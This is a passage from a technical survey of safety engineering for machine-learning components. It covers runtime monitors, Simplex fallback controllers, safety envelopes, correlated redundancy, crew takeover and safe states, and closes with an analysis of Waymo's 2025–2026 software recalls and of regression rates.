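The monitor in the 10,000-output example would score √(0.5 × 0.7), or about 0.59. A monitor that rejects everything would score zero, because the second share would be zero. A common alternative, the F1 score, led to thresholds that rejected every test image in 116 of 864 trials. But the formula gives both shares equal weight, and a landing aid may need a measure that gives much more weight to wrong outputs. The published comparisons also mostly rank the four approaches, so they show less clearly how much better one was than another.

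This result is a problem for anyone who wants a monitor to protect against unexpected threats, because a monitor works best against threats that developers can already illustrate with examples. Dang and colleagues point out that developers would normally put such examples into the training set. Setting the runway monitor's threshold with images of low sun is sensible if low sun is a known danger, but it gives no assurance that the monitor will catch errors caused by a smeared lens.

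### Monitors for end-to-end driving models

An end-to-end driving model turns camera images directly into a planned path. Its failures can be easier to define than misplaced bounding boxes in object detection, because the car either hits something or does not. Two studies from autumn 2026 disagree on where a monitor should look for warning signs.

Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, read the model's internal values. The model already computes a list of numbers for each nearby road user, for the car's own motion and for parts of the road. A small monitor learns to turn each list into a risk score. It combines N scores s₁ to s_N into one warning:

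log[(exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_N)) / N]

If three road users score 0 and a fourth scores 4, the ordinary average is 1, but this formula gives 2.7, so one dangerous pedestrian in a crowd still raises the result noticeably. The monitor trains on recorded drives to recognise the two seconds before a collision, a missed red light or stop sign, or a departure from the route.

They tested the new monitor on three driving models with Bench2Drive, a set of 220 simulated routes on which the model's decisions affect what happens next. On one model, DriveTransformer, its AUROC was 0.833, compared with 0.715 for a simpler monitor that detects sudden changes of plan. With false alarms in 5 per cent of frames, the new monitor warned before 49.7 per cent of failures and the simpler one before 50.5 per cent.

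These warning rates are less informative than they look. A failure counts as predicted if at least one alarm occurs in the 40 frames (two seconds) before it. A monitor that raised alarms at random in 5 per cent of frames would therefore predict 87 per cent of failures, though its warnings would be useless. Real alarms tend to occur in consecutive frames, so the chance level for these monitors is lower, but not zero. Liang and colleagues also chose the threshold for this comparison on the test routes themselves, so the results are somewhat optimistic. Even so, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent means three seconds of false alarms in every minute of safe driving.

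Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, asked whether a monitor needs internal values. They used recorded drives and VAD, a model Liang and colleagues also tested, and counted a plan as a failure if its average error exceeded two metres. A monitor trained on 512 internal values reached an AUROC of 0.868, while one trained on only 24 numbers (the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path) reached 0.924. Adding the internal values to those 24 numbers did not clearly improve the result.

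The planned path partly determines whether the plan counts as a failure, so the comparison could favour the monitor that receives the path as input. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated the test with failures that also depended on nearby vehicles and road edges, which were not inputs to the simpler monitor. The internal values still added no measurable benefit.

They found the same pattern in LaneSegNet, a network that draws a map of the lanes around the car:

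| What the monitor used | AUROC for large map errors |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity of the internal values | 0.729 |
| Internal values, trained on known errors | 0.780 |
| The finished map, trained on known errors | 0.825 |

Unfamiliarity was the weakest sign, which fits the argument of Guérin and colleagues. The disagreement with Liang and colleagues may come from what each study used for comparison. Advani and colleagues trained their output-based monitor on the same failures as the internal one, while Liang and colleagues compared theirs with risk scores adapted from earlier methods. Recorded drives also differ from simulation because a bad plan doesn't change what happens next in a recording. The sensible order for a developer is to train a monitor on the outputs first and add internal values only if they improve it. Outputs are also easier to obtain when another company supplies the model.

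All of these tests used simulations or recorded data. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, most of them outside safety engineering. Of the 78 sources that presented a method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated it in live operation.

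## Containing errors with redundancy, safety envelopes and safe states

After a monitor rejects a wrong bounding box, the aircraft is still descending, and something has to steer it away from the ground while there is time. The textbook chapter *Safety* illustrates the point with a gas tank, an example it takes from Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas at a set pressure makes even a thin-walled tank safe. Better training data are like the thicker walls, because they make errors rarer without making any single error less dangerous, so designers still need a mechanism that keeps errors from causing harm.

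### A trusted controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture pairs a controller that nobody can fully verify with a simpler one that engineers can. Lui Sha, now at the University of Illinois, pioneered it as a way to try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment. As *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes it, a decision module switches between the two controllers in both directions. Each control cycle works like this:

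1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. The decision module checks whether the trusted controller could still recover the system from its current state.
3. If it could, the proposed action goes to the motors. If not, the trusted controller takes over.
4. The learned controller gets control back once the system is well away from danger.

The second step is the difficult one because a switch that waits until the system is visibly failing may act too late for any backup to help. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) therefore requires the backup to start before the system's path becomes unsafe. To meet this requirement, engineers have to estimate the region of attraction, the set of states from which the trusted controller will bring the system back to balance.

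Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, did this for a pole that a motor-driven arm has to keep upright. The state x consists of two angles and two angular speeds, and a matrix P weights them. The estimated region contains every state for which

xᵀPx < 1

The left side is an instability index that equals 0 when the pole is upright and still. The trusted controller takes over when the index reaches 1 and keeps control until it falls below 0.1. Without the gap between these thresholds, the two controllers could alternate rapidly and destabilise the pole themselves.

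A simplified index with invented limits shows why speed has to be included:

index = (tilt / 10°)² + (angular speed / 50° per second)²

A motionless pole tilted by 8 degrees scores 0.64 and is recoverable. A pole at the same tilt but falling at 40 degrees per second scores 1.28, and the switch should already have happened.

Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that their rule checks only the current state, so a single bad command could move the pole from inside the region to an unrecoverable state in one step. Predicting the next state would prevent this, but they left the prediction out because computing time was limited and their estimated region was much smaller than the real one. The problem never occurred in their experiments. Leaving it out is acceptable for a laboratory pendulum, but an aircraft would need the prediction.

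A small estimated region also limits how freely the learned controller can act, as Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. They give a mobile robot several trusted controllers and compute the region for its current situation as it drives. They report that the robot stayed safe when they injected faults.

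### Two domains on one chip

Nesti and colleagues used the pendulum as one of two tests of an architecture for deep-learning systems. The architecture runs on a single AMD Zynq UltraScale+ chip and uses a hypervisor, software that divides one computer into separate virtual machines. One machine runs Linux and the neural network. The second reads the safety-related sensors, drives the motors, and runs the monitor and the trusted controller. The network can reach the motors only through the second machine. This separation is useful because neural-network software is large, open to attack and irregular in its timing.

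The pendulum's monitor runs every 2 milliseconds and its control task every 4. The monitor also checks that the network's latest answer is fresh, so either a late command or a dangerous state can trigger the switch. In 10,000 samples, the round trip through the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, so the slowest met the 4-millisecond deadline by 0.02 milliseconds. The freshness check is essential because these measurements don't rule out missed deadlines. If the samples were independent, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 3 missed deadlines in 10,000 cycles, or four or five a minute.

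In the published example, a push drove the pole towards instability, the trusted controller brought it back, and the network resumed control. This shows that the mechanism works, but Nesti and colleagues report no success rate over many pushes.

Because the landing system's learned component does not steer, a Simplex design would treat the whole vision-guided approach as the untrusted side. The trusted side could be a go-around, in which the aircraft breaks off the approach and climbs away using its other instruments.

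### Safety envelopes

For their second test, Nesti and colleagues had a small rover drive along a corridor that might contain unexpected obstacles. It is hard to write equations for everything that could happen there, so they instead used a safety envelope, which limits what the system may do regardless of the model's output.

The rover's envelope depends on distances measured by a laser scanner. As the rover gets closer to a wall or obstacle, the safe side limits its speed first to 1.5 metres per second and then to 1. If the rover gets closer still, the safe side stops it, and a person has to approve the restart. The scanner delivers data every 100 milliseconds. At its top speed of about 3 metres per second, the rover travels about 30 centimetres between scans, so the zones have to allow for that distance as well as for braking.

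The envelope worked when the researchers sent the rover towards a wall at nearly top speed. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop command came within one scan. They also imitated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands, and the envelope reduced the doubled commands near the walls.

The side zones are weaker than these results suggest. Nesti and colleagues made them small to avoid constant false stops in a two-metre-wide corridor, and considered them sufficient because the network's speed commands never exceed 1 metre per second. But that limit is part of the untrusted side of the system, and the imitation attack removed it. The rover still completed the course, though this is only one success without the speed limit that justified the small zones.

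### When the envelope relies on the same perception

An envelope can only be as good as its measurements. Suppose that a car must always be able to stop before the nearest obstacle. With a reaction time of t and braking at a, its stopping distance from speed v is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

If t is 0.5 seconds and a is 5 metres per second squared, a car with an obstacle 50 metres ahead may drive at up to 20 metres per second. If the learned detector places the obstacle at 60 metres, the envelope allows 22.1 metres per second, and a car driving at that speed hits the obstacle at 10 metres per second without breaking the rule. If the detector misses the obstacle, the envelope sets no limit.

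The same would happen on the approach to a runway. An envelope might prohibit descent below 100 metres unless the aircraft is within 20 metres of the runway line. If the detector has picked out a parallel runway 250 metres away, the vision system reports an offset of zero from the wrong line, and the check passes. The envelope has to use position data from satellite navigation or another source separate from the vision system.

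*Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) deals with this problem for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for safe distances between road users. Errors in position or speed can lead to unsafe plans even when the software applies the rules correctly. The paper proposes a simpler monitor that checks whether the perception data are plausible and consistent with sensor measurements. The monitor can detect only some errors, so it checks mainly for those that would matter for the safe distance. One example is a speed error of about 3 metres per second, the typical difference between a standing pedestrian and a moving one.

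*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) goes further and gives the safety layer its own obstacle detector. This detector applies geometry to laser-scanner data, without learning, and is certain to detect any obstacle tall enough for its distance. This guarantee also sets a maximum safe speed. If the learned detector misses a critical obstacle, the safety layer stops the car.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, asked whether the safety layer may use any learned information at all. They proved that it must not take data from a stage that also feeds the detector it is checking. Suppose that a faulty pre-processing stage has misled the detector. Without the extra link, the safety layer blocks the error. With it, the probability that the error reaches the planner becomes

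f₁ × f₃

where f₁ is the probability that an error passes from the detector to the planner, and f₃ the probability that the fault passes from the shared stage to the safety layer. If these are 0.9 and 0.5, the guarantee of zero has become 0.45.

They do allow learned information from a function that does not feed the detector, and chose lane detection. Knowing the lanes, the safety layer can ease off the throttle for an obstacle in the next lane instead of making an emergency stop. They tested this in a driving simulator with obstacles that the learned system missed, using ten runs for each design and situation:

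| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Safety layer without lane information | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Safety layer with lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The simple envelope in the second row prevented every collision, but it also ended nine of ten journeys that were never in danger.

 

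The improvement in the third row comes with a risk, though, because the lane estimates and the obstacle detections come from one end-to-end network that uses the same camera and laser data for both. A fault in a stage they share could corrupt both outputs, and the proof holds only if no such path exists. The tests could not reveal this problem because Bansal and colleagues assumed that lane detection was correct throughout. They also assumed working sensors and stationary obstacles.

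### Two components that are wrong together

A separate source helps only if it is right when the first one is wrong. For two components with error probabilities p₁ and p₂, the probability that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

The first term is the probability under independence. The correlation ρ measures how strongly the errors occur together, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for components that are always wrong at the same time. If each component is wrong on 1 input in 100, the results are:

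| ρ | Both wrong | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 1 time |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 2 times |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 11 times |
| 0.3 | 0.0031 | 31 times |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 times |

With a correlation of 0.3, adding the second component cuts the error rate to about a third of its original value, but a designer who assumed independent errors would expect a hundredth. Better components do not solve the problem. If both error rates fall to 1 in 1,000 and the correlation stays at 0.3, the probability of a joint error is 0.0003, 300 times what it would be if the errors were independent.

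Comparing the outputs of two redundant components will reveal an error if the components are wrong in different ways, but not if both make the same mistake, such as drawing a bounding box around a parallel runway instead of the intended one.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The best-known test of independence concerns ordinary programs. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from one specification, and the system takes the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported on 27 programs that students at two American universities had written for a simple anti-missile system. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

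Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99 per cent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that there would have been about 127 such inputs if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two inputs.

Failures were strongly dependent in one pair of programs. The program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and the one from California failed on all of those and 613 others. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed on the same input in the million tests. These counts give a correlation of about 0.59 between their failures.

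Knight and Leveson found that about half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds. The researchers thought some parts of a problem might be harder than others, so that people working separately make the same mistakes there. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct.

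The students had little professional experience and the programs were short, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Knight and Leveson answered criticism from supporters of N-version programming in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had claimed only that the method may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it is useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Of 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. If these programs had failed independently, 115 joint failures would be expected in a million inputs, but there were 429. Many of the programs had the same geometry error. They used the circle through three points when the task required the smallest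 circle containing them.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of this reduction came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, since the other 47 averaged only 173. Voting did much less against the shared mistake, because a majority vote cannot correct a mistake that the majority makes. About two thirds of the groups had no failures, and the rest failed 416 times on average, close to the maximum of 419.

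Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot easily establish independence either for life-critical software. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same run once in 10 billion runs. By the 3/n rule, confirming that rate would take 30 billion runs without a joint failure.

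### Networks and sensors

Neural networks can also share causes of error. Two runway detectors with different designs will both have trouble with low sun if they learned from the same images. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) examined networks that process data from the same sensor and found that their errors were not generally correlated weakly enough for redundancy to reduce testing. The finding does not directly apply to networks that use different sensors, but the paper warns against assuming independence there too.

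Using different types of sensor removes some common causes of failure. Direct sunlight can blind a camera while radar continues to measure distance. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) identifies other faults that affect the combined result whatever sensors are used. A software delay can corrupt data before the system combines them. A calibration fault means the system uses an incorrect orientation for a sensor that appears healthy. An error of one degree shifts the apparent position of an object 3,000 metres away by 52 metres. The paper bases its argument on how the faults work and does not measure how often sensors fail together, so it supplies no value of ρ.

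*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) distinguishes two ways to make redundant components different. Design diversity means using different models, training data and development teams, while functional diversity means using different inputs and tasks. Knight and Leveson found that separate teams still made shared mistakes, which is a reason to prefer functional diversity. For the landing system, checking the detector against satellite navigation is therefore better than adding a second camera network.

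Even this pair could fail from a common cause. The detector's training labels and the navigation check both depend on the runway's coordinates. If those coordinates come from the same database and one of them is wrong, the detector and the check could agree on the wrong position. Morikawa and Matsubara require developers to search for such common causes with an FMEA and remove them before relying on a monitor.

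### The time budget

Containment also has to be fast enough:

detection time + decision time + manoeuvre time < time until harm

For the landing system, height in metres is easier to work with. The aircraft flies at about 71.5 metres per second and, on a 3-degree approach, sinks 3.7 metres every second. Suppose that the monitor raises an alarm after one second of disagreement, and that the aircraft then slows its descent by 1 metre per second every second until it starts to climb. It should stay at least 10 metres above the ground. These values are invented, and a real design would use measurements from the aircraft type.

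| | Autopilot starts the go-around | Crew starts the go-around |
|---|---|---|
| Height lost during detection (1 second) | 3.7 m | 3.7 m |
| Height lost during the decision (0.5 or 3 seconds) | 1.9 m | 11.2 m |
| Height lost before the aircraft climbs | 7.0 m | 7.0 m |
| Clearance above the ground | 10 m | 10 m |
| Height needed when the error begins | 23 m | 32 m |
| Distance from the runway at that height | 430 m | 610 m |

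The vision system works down to 280 metres from the runway. If the crew has to start the go-around, an error that begins in the last 330 metres of that range leaves too little height for it, however reliable the monitor is. The aircraft covers this stretch in less than five seconds. On the shallowest permitted approach, 1.8 degrees, the limit moves out to about 680 metres because the aircraft is lower at every distance.

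A monitor can raise fewer false alarms if it waits longer for confirmation, but each extra second uses another 72 metres of the approach. Designers can reduce this conflict by making the autopilot climb away by default. It could do so at 700 metres unless the vision system and satellite navigation have agreed for the previous ten seconds. It would then need no alarm to act on an error that began before that point, but later errors would still need another defence.

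### Handing over to a person

Many designs end with a person taking over. This is a containment measure like any other, and it has a failure rate. Suppose again that the detector boxes the wrong runway on 1 approach in 1,000 and the run-time check catches 99 per cent of these errors. That would just meet the limit of 1 uncontrolled error in 100,000 approaches if every alarm led to a successful go-around. If the crew responds correctly and in time to 95 per cent of alarms, the rate is

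0.001 × (1 − 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.00006

or 6 in 100,000, six times the limit. To meet it, the check and the crew would each have to succeed about 99.5 per cent of the time. By the 3/n rule, supporting that figure for the crew would take about 600 simulated takeovers without a failure.

A takeover planned around the average reaction time leaves slower crews without enough time. A crew that needs six seconds to decide instead of three has to be alerted about 825 metres from the runway instead of 610. Trials therefore have to measure the slowest responses, and whether the manoeuvre succeeded, under realistic conditions. Pilots who expect an alarm in every trial will probably respond faster than pilots who have not seen one for months. Conditions that confuse the detector, such as low sun, may also affect the crew, so it is not safe to multiply the two success rates without checking that they are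 independent.

People are better suited to decisions that can wait. The rover stops by itself and needs a person only to approve the restart, so a slow answer causes nothing worse than a delay. In the landing system, the autopilot could start the go-around, and the crew could then decide whether to try again.

### Choosing a safe state

A safe state is a condition that a system can enter after an error to keep the risk acceptable. Knight and Leveson describe two systems from the 1980s that each compared the results of two programs. When the programs controlling railway signals near Gothenburg disagreed, the signals turned red. When those controlling the wing flaps of the Airbus A310 disagreed for too long, the system disconnected, and the crew used backup procedures to continue the flight and land. Both systems detected errors in the same way, but they responded differently because a train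 can usually stop, while an aircraft has to keep flying.

The pendulum has no state in which the controller can switch off, because the pole would fall. Its trusted controller therefore has to keep working for as long as the network is disconnected. A design of this kind needs a backup that can run for a long time.

A car that responds to a fault by stopping in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle. A driver approaching at 30 metres per second, with a reaction time of one second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, needs 105 metres to stop. If fog or a bend hides the stopped car until the driver is 80 metres away, braking alone will not prevent a crash. Slowing down and driving to the hard shoulder would be safer, provided that the car can still find the shoulder. If the fault has disabled the car's perception, stopping in the lane may be the least dangerous option.

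The simulated tests of the safety layer could not show this danger because the roads had no other traffic. In a different simulator, Bansal and colleagues also tried having the safety layer pass the missed obstacle's position to the planner instead of bringing the car to a full stop. The car avoided the obstacle and completed the route in 29 of 39 runs. The safety layer would still make an emergency stop if a plan did not meet its constraints.

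A go-around works only if the engines respond, the path ahead is clear and the aircraft has enough fuel for another approach. If fuel is low, the crew may do better to continue by hand to a runway they can see. The usual go-around path may also be unsafe because another aircraft is climbing from the parallel runway, in which case the crew needs a different path. The landing system therefore has to check which fallbacks are available before the approach begins, and check each one again before the last point at which it can still work.

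## Correcting faults after incidents in service

A go-around saves one landing but leaves the detector as it was. The gap in its training images can cause the same error on the next similar approach, on every aircraft that carries the same network. Someone therefore has to correct the fault in service. For the landing system, the work might go like this:

1. Report: a crew reports that the aircraft lined up with the parallel runway.
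2. Diagnosis: engineers replay the recorded images and work out which component went wrong and why.
3. Interim limit: the operator bars the system from airports with parallel runways until a repair is ready.
4. Change: the developers add images and retrain the network, or pass the crew's runway selection to the vision system.
5. Tests: they run the new version on this approach, on similar ones, and on everything the old version got right.
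6. Release: a few aircraft receive the new version, then the rest, and the operator lifts the limit.
7. Check: the operator compares the number of wrong-runway errors per approach before and after the change.

The operator can set the interim limit within hours, before knowing the cause, because the limit depends only on the circumstances of the incident.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, filed three recalls between December 2025 and June 2026 that show parts of this loop. A company that recalls a vehicle in the United States must send a dated account to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo owns the cars and updates their software itself, so no customer had to bring one back.

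| | School buses | Flooded roads | Construction zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 3,067 | 3,791 | 3,871 |
| First event in the filing | 22 September 2025 | 20 April 2026 | 11 April 2026 |
| Interim limit on use | None in the filing | Same day, through weather rules and maps | Freeway limits in April and again from 19 May |
| Software remedy | 5 to 17 November 2025 | Still in development in May 2026 | 16 to 29 June 2026 |
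| Decision to recall | 2 December 2025 | 24 April 2026 | 8 June 2026 |
| Later results | Most incidents NHTSA counted came after the remedy | Service paused in two cities in May 2026 | 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November 2026 |

### The school-bus recall

Drivers in every US state must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped, or began to, and then drove on too soon. The software already had a feature for staying clear of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the waiting car as an obstruction to the bus and made the car drive on.

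In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then passed the bus. Waymo's engineers found the behaviour in October, while looking into a rise in such events. The remedy stops the software from prioritising clearing the way over waiting. Waymo links 12 traffic citations to the fault and reports no collisions.

Eight weeks passed between the first known case and the last update. Waymo could have kept its cars off the road in Austin, Texas, while school buses were running. On 20 November the city's school district demanded this from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3:00 to 7:00 in the afternoon, but Waymo "disagreed", according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo could also have gone back to its earlier software. That would probably have removed the behaviour, which appeared only with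 the August release, but also any improvements in that release.

The violations continued after the update. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists four, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the district's count for the school year to 24. In early December the district had lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two cars. A test that short is unlikely to expose a rare fault. If a car wrongly passes 1 bus in 1,000, a test with 100 encounters will show no violations about nine times out of ten.

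The violation on 12 January happened differently from those in the recall. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigators, the car stopped and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The investigators have not yet given a probable cause.

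A fault tree for this hazard would have "the car passes a stopped school bus" at the top, with an OR gate below it. One branch is the mistaken attempt to clear the way, and another is a wrong answer from a remote assistant. The November update dealt with the first branch. A test that replayed only the September and October cases would have passed even though the hazard remained.

There was already some evidence for other branches in November. NHTSA wrote to Waymo that the district had documented 19 violations, while Waymo attributed only 12 citations across all cities to the fault. Differences in the dates covered may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

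On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. Opening a query does not mean that NHTSA has found that the remedy failed. Most of the incidents identified in its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when every car had the new software, and NHTSA also has to establish what caused these later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, which also quotes Waymo as saying that it has received no citations since March 2026.

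### The flooded-road recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-per-hour speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but kept going. Ferrell (2026) reported in *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters* that the flood carried the car into a creek in San Antonio.

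More training images of floods might not have helped, because the system had detected the water. The weak point was its response, since slowing down does not achieve a safe state in front of deep water. A designer might choose that response because it is sensible for a puddle and stopping on a fast road has dangers of its own. The equivalent in the landing system would be a monitor that correctly reports an approach to the wrong runway, and an autopilot that responds only by descending more slowly.

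The same day, Waymo used weather rules and changes to the cars' maps to stop them from driving at times and in places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. The filing describes only these tighter limits on where and when the cars could drive, although some press reports said the cars had been withdrawn from the streets.

Such a limit depends on accurate forecasts and maps, and a road can flood where nobody expected it. About a month later, Hawkins, a transport journalist, reported that Waymo had paused service altogether in Atlanta and San Antonio because of flooded roads. The company evidently no longer considered the April limits sufficient there. NHTSA meanwhile told Waymo to file an amended report because the first one had no final remedy.

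### The construction-zone recall

The construction-zone recall began with six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes cars that drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned freeway roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures and their response to them.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane. Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Knowing about planned closures in advance would not necessarily prevent either fault. The April measures may well have worked for ramp signs in Phoenix without addressing what caused the same hazard here.

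On 19 May Waymo restricted freeway driving again. Hawkins reported that the suspension applied to all its US markets. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, 37 days later, while the software update was still reaching the last vehicles. (Waymo does not report whether it kept cars without the update off the freeways until they had it.)

In the first version of the filing, dated 17 June, Waymo promised only software improvements and new procedures. The amended version of 2 July is more useful because it describes the changes. The new software recognises construction zones better and gives them more weight against other hazards. It also slows the car when the car may already be in one, and Waymo extended what remote assistants can do in that situation. The last two changes are reactive measures for cases where a car still gets past the cones. The January school-bus case is a reason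 not to expect too much from the remote assistants.

Three months after the update, cars were again entering closed lanes. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which cites a new recall filing, counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November 2026 and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. That makes 11 incidents in 40 days, compared with 13 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May. The periods are not strictly comparable, because freeway limits applied for part of the spring and the fleet had grown by the autumn, but the counts do not show a large improvement.

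This time California's motor vehicle department barred the cars from the state's freeways, after three had entered construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Waymo filed the new recall days later, for all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Waymo stopped freeway trips while it worked on a remedy.

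A second recall filed the same day followed a different order, becoming public only after the repair was complete. On 8 May a Waymo car stopped for a police officer who was directing traffic by hand. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from view, and the car moved off and collided with another vehicle. AutoSpies reports that Waymo began sending out a software update in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished in early November.

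### Missing causes and missing rates

Waymo left the field for the cause blank in all three filings. The descriptions of the defects give some idea of where things went wrong, but not whether the component responsible was a learned one. Developers often use neural networks to predict what other road users will do, and the August change to the prediction method may have been a retraining, but it may equally have been new code. The rule about not blocking priority vehicles sounds hand-written, though a network could have learned it. In the construction filing, Waymo doesn't separate the cars that failed to recognise the zone from those that recognised it and gave it too little weight.

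Retraining is harder to judge as a repair than changing a rule that ranks two goals, because retraining can change the component's output for any input. The rule change affects the situations in which both goals apply, and engineers can list many of those.

The public documents also lack rates. A count of incidents is meaningful only relative to the number of occasions on which one could have happened:

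incident rate = incidents / exposure

Distance is the easiest measure of exposure to find. In October 2025, NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. The 12 citations in the recall fell within about seven weeks, or roughly one per 1.2 million miles. Encounters with stopped school buses would be a better measure, because most of those miles involved no school bus. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer put these encounters at "thousands" a week. At an assumed 5,000 a week, the 12 citations come to about one per 3,000 encounters.

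The regulator's statement that most incidents came after the fix is easy to misread because it gives no rate. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, and the period from the fix to the query was 51 weeks. If there were 20 incidents before the fix and 25 after it, the average would fall from 2.2 a week to 0.5, a drop of nearly 80 per cent, even though most incidents came later. If all 25 happened by the end of March, which would fit Waymo's statement about citations, the average over the 19 weeks after the fix would be 1.3 a week, a drop of about 40 per cent. School holidays and the growth of the fleet would also change these figures.

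The real counts are not public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the opening document, reports that NHTSA marked the totals confidential.

Waymo itself could check the fix fairly quickly if it records every encounter. By the 3/n rule, 9,000 encounters without a violation would support a rate below 1 in 3,000. That would take about two school weeks at the assumed 5,000 encounters a week. Showing a tenfold improvement would take 90,000 encounters, or 18 school weeks. Any such count had to restart after the violations in December and January.

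### When an update breaks what used to work

The school-bus fault was itself a regression, meaning that the new version mishandled a case the old one had handled correctly. After Waymo changed how its software predicted other road users' intentions, its cars no longer reliably waited for school buses.

Regressions are hard to avoid when retraining a network because all inputs share its weights. The training algorithm lowers the average loss, so it can make results slightly worse on many familiar images while making them much better on the new ones. The network may then get a familiar image wrong if it only just got it right before.

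The regression rate is

R = (inputs the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) / (all inputs)

Suppose that engineers retrain the runway detector after an incident and run both versions on the same 10,000 approaches:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,730 | 70 |
| Old version wrong | 120 | 80 |

The old version was wrong on 200 approaches and the new one on 150, so the error rate fell from 2 to 1.5 per cent. The new version corrected 120 of the old errors but got 70 approaches wrong that the old version had got right, which makes R 0.7 per cent. A developer who looks only at the totals sees 50 fewer errors and misses these 70. If all 70 are at one airport where the system had worked for years, crews there have good reason to trust it and no warning that it has changed.

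The change in accuracy equals the share of inputs repaired minus the share broken, so R is at least as large as any net loss of accuracy. In the place-recognition tests described earlier, this means that at least 9.5 per cent of the unaltered photographs went from right to wrong after SuperVLAD was given ordinary adversarial training, and at least 2.2 per cent after ARAFT. Both figures come from training against attacks, and retraining that only adds missing images may do much less damage. Waymo gives no regression rate for any of its remedies.

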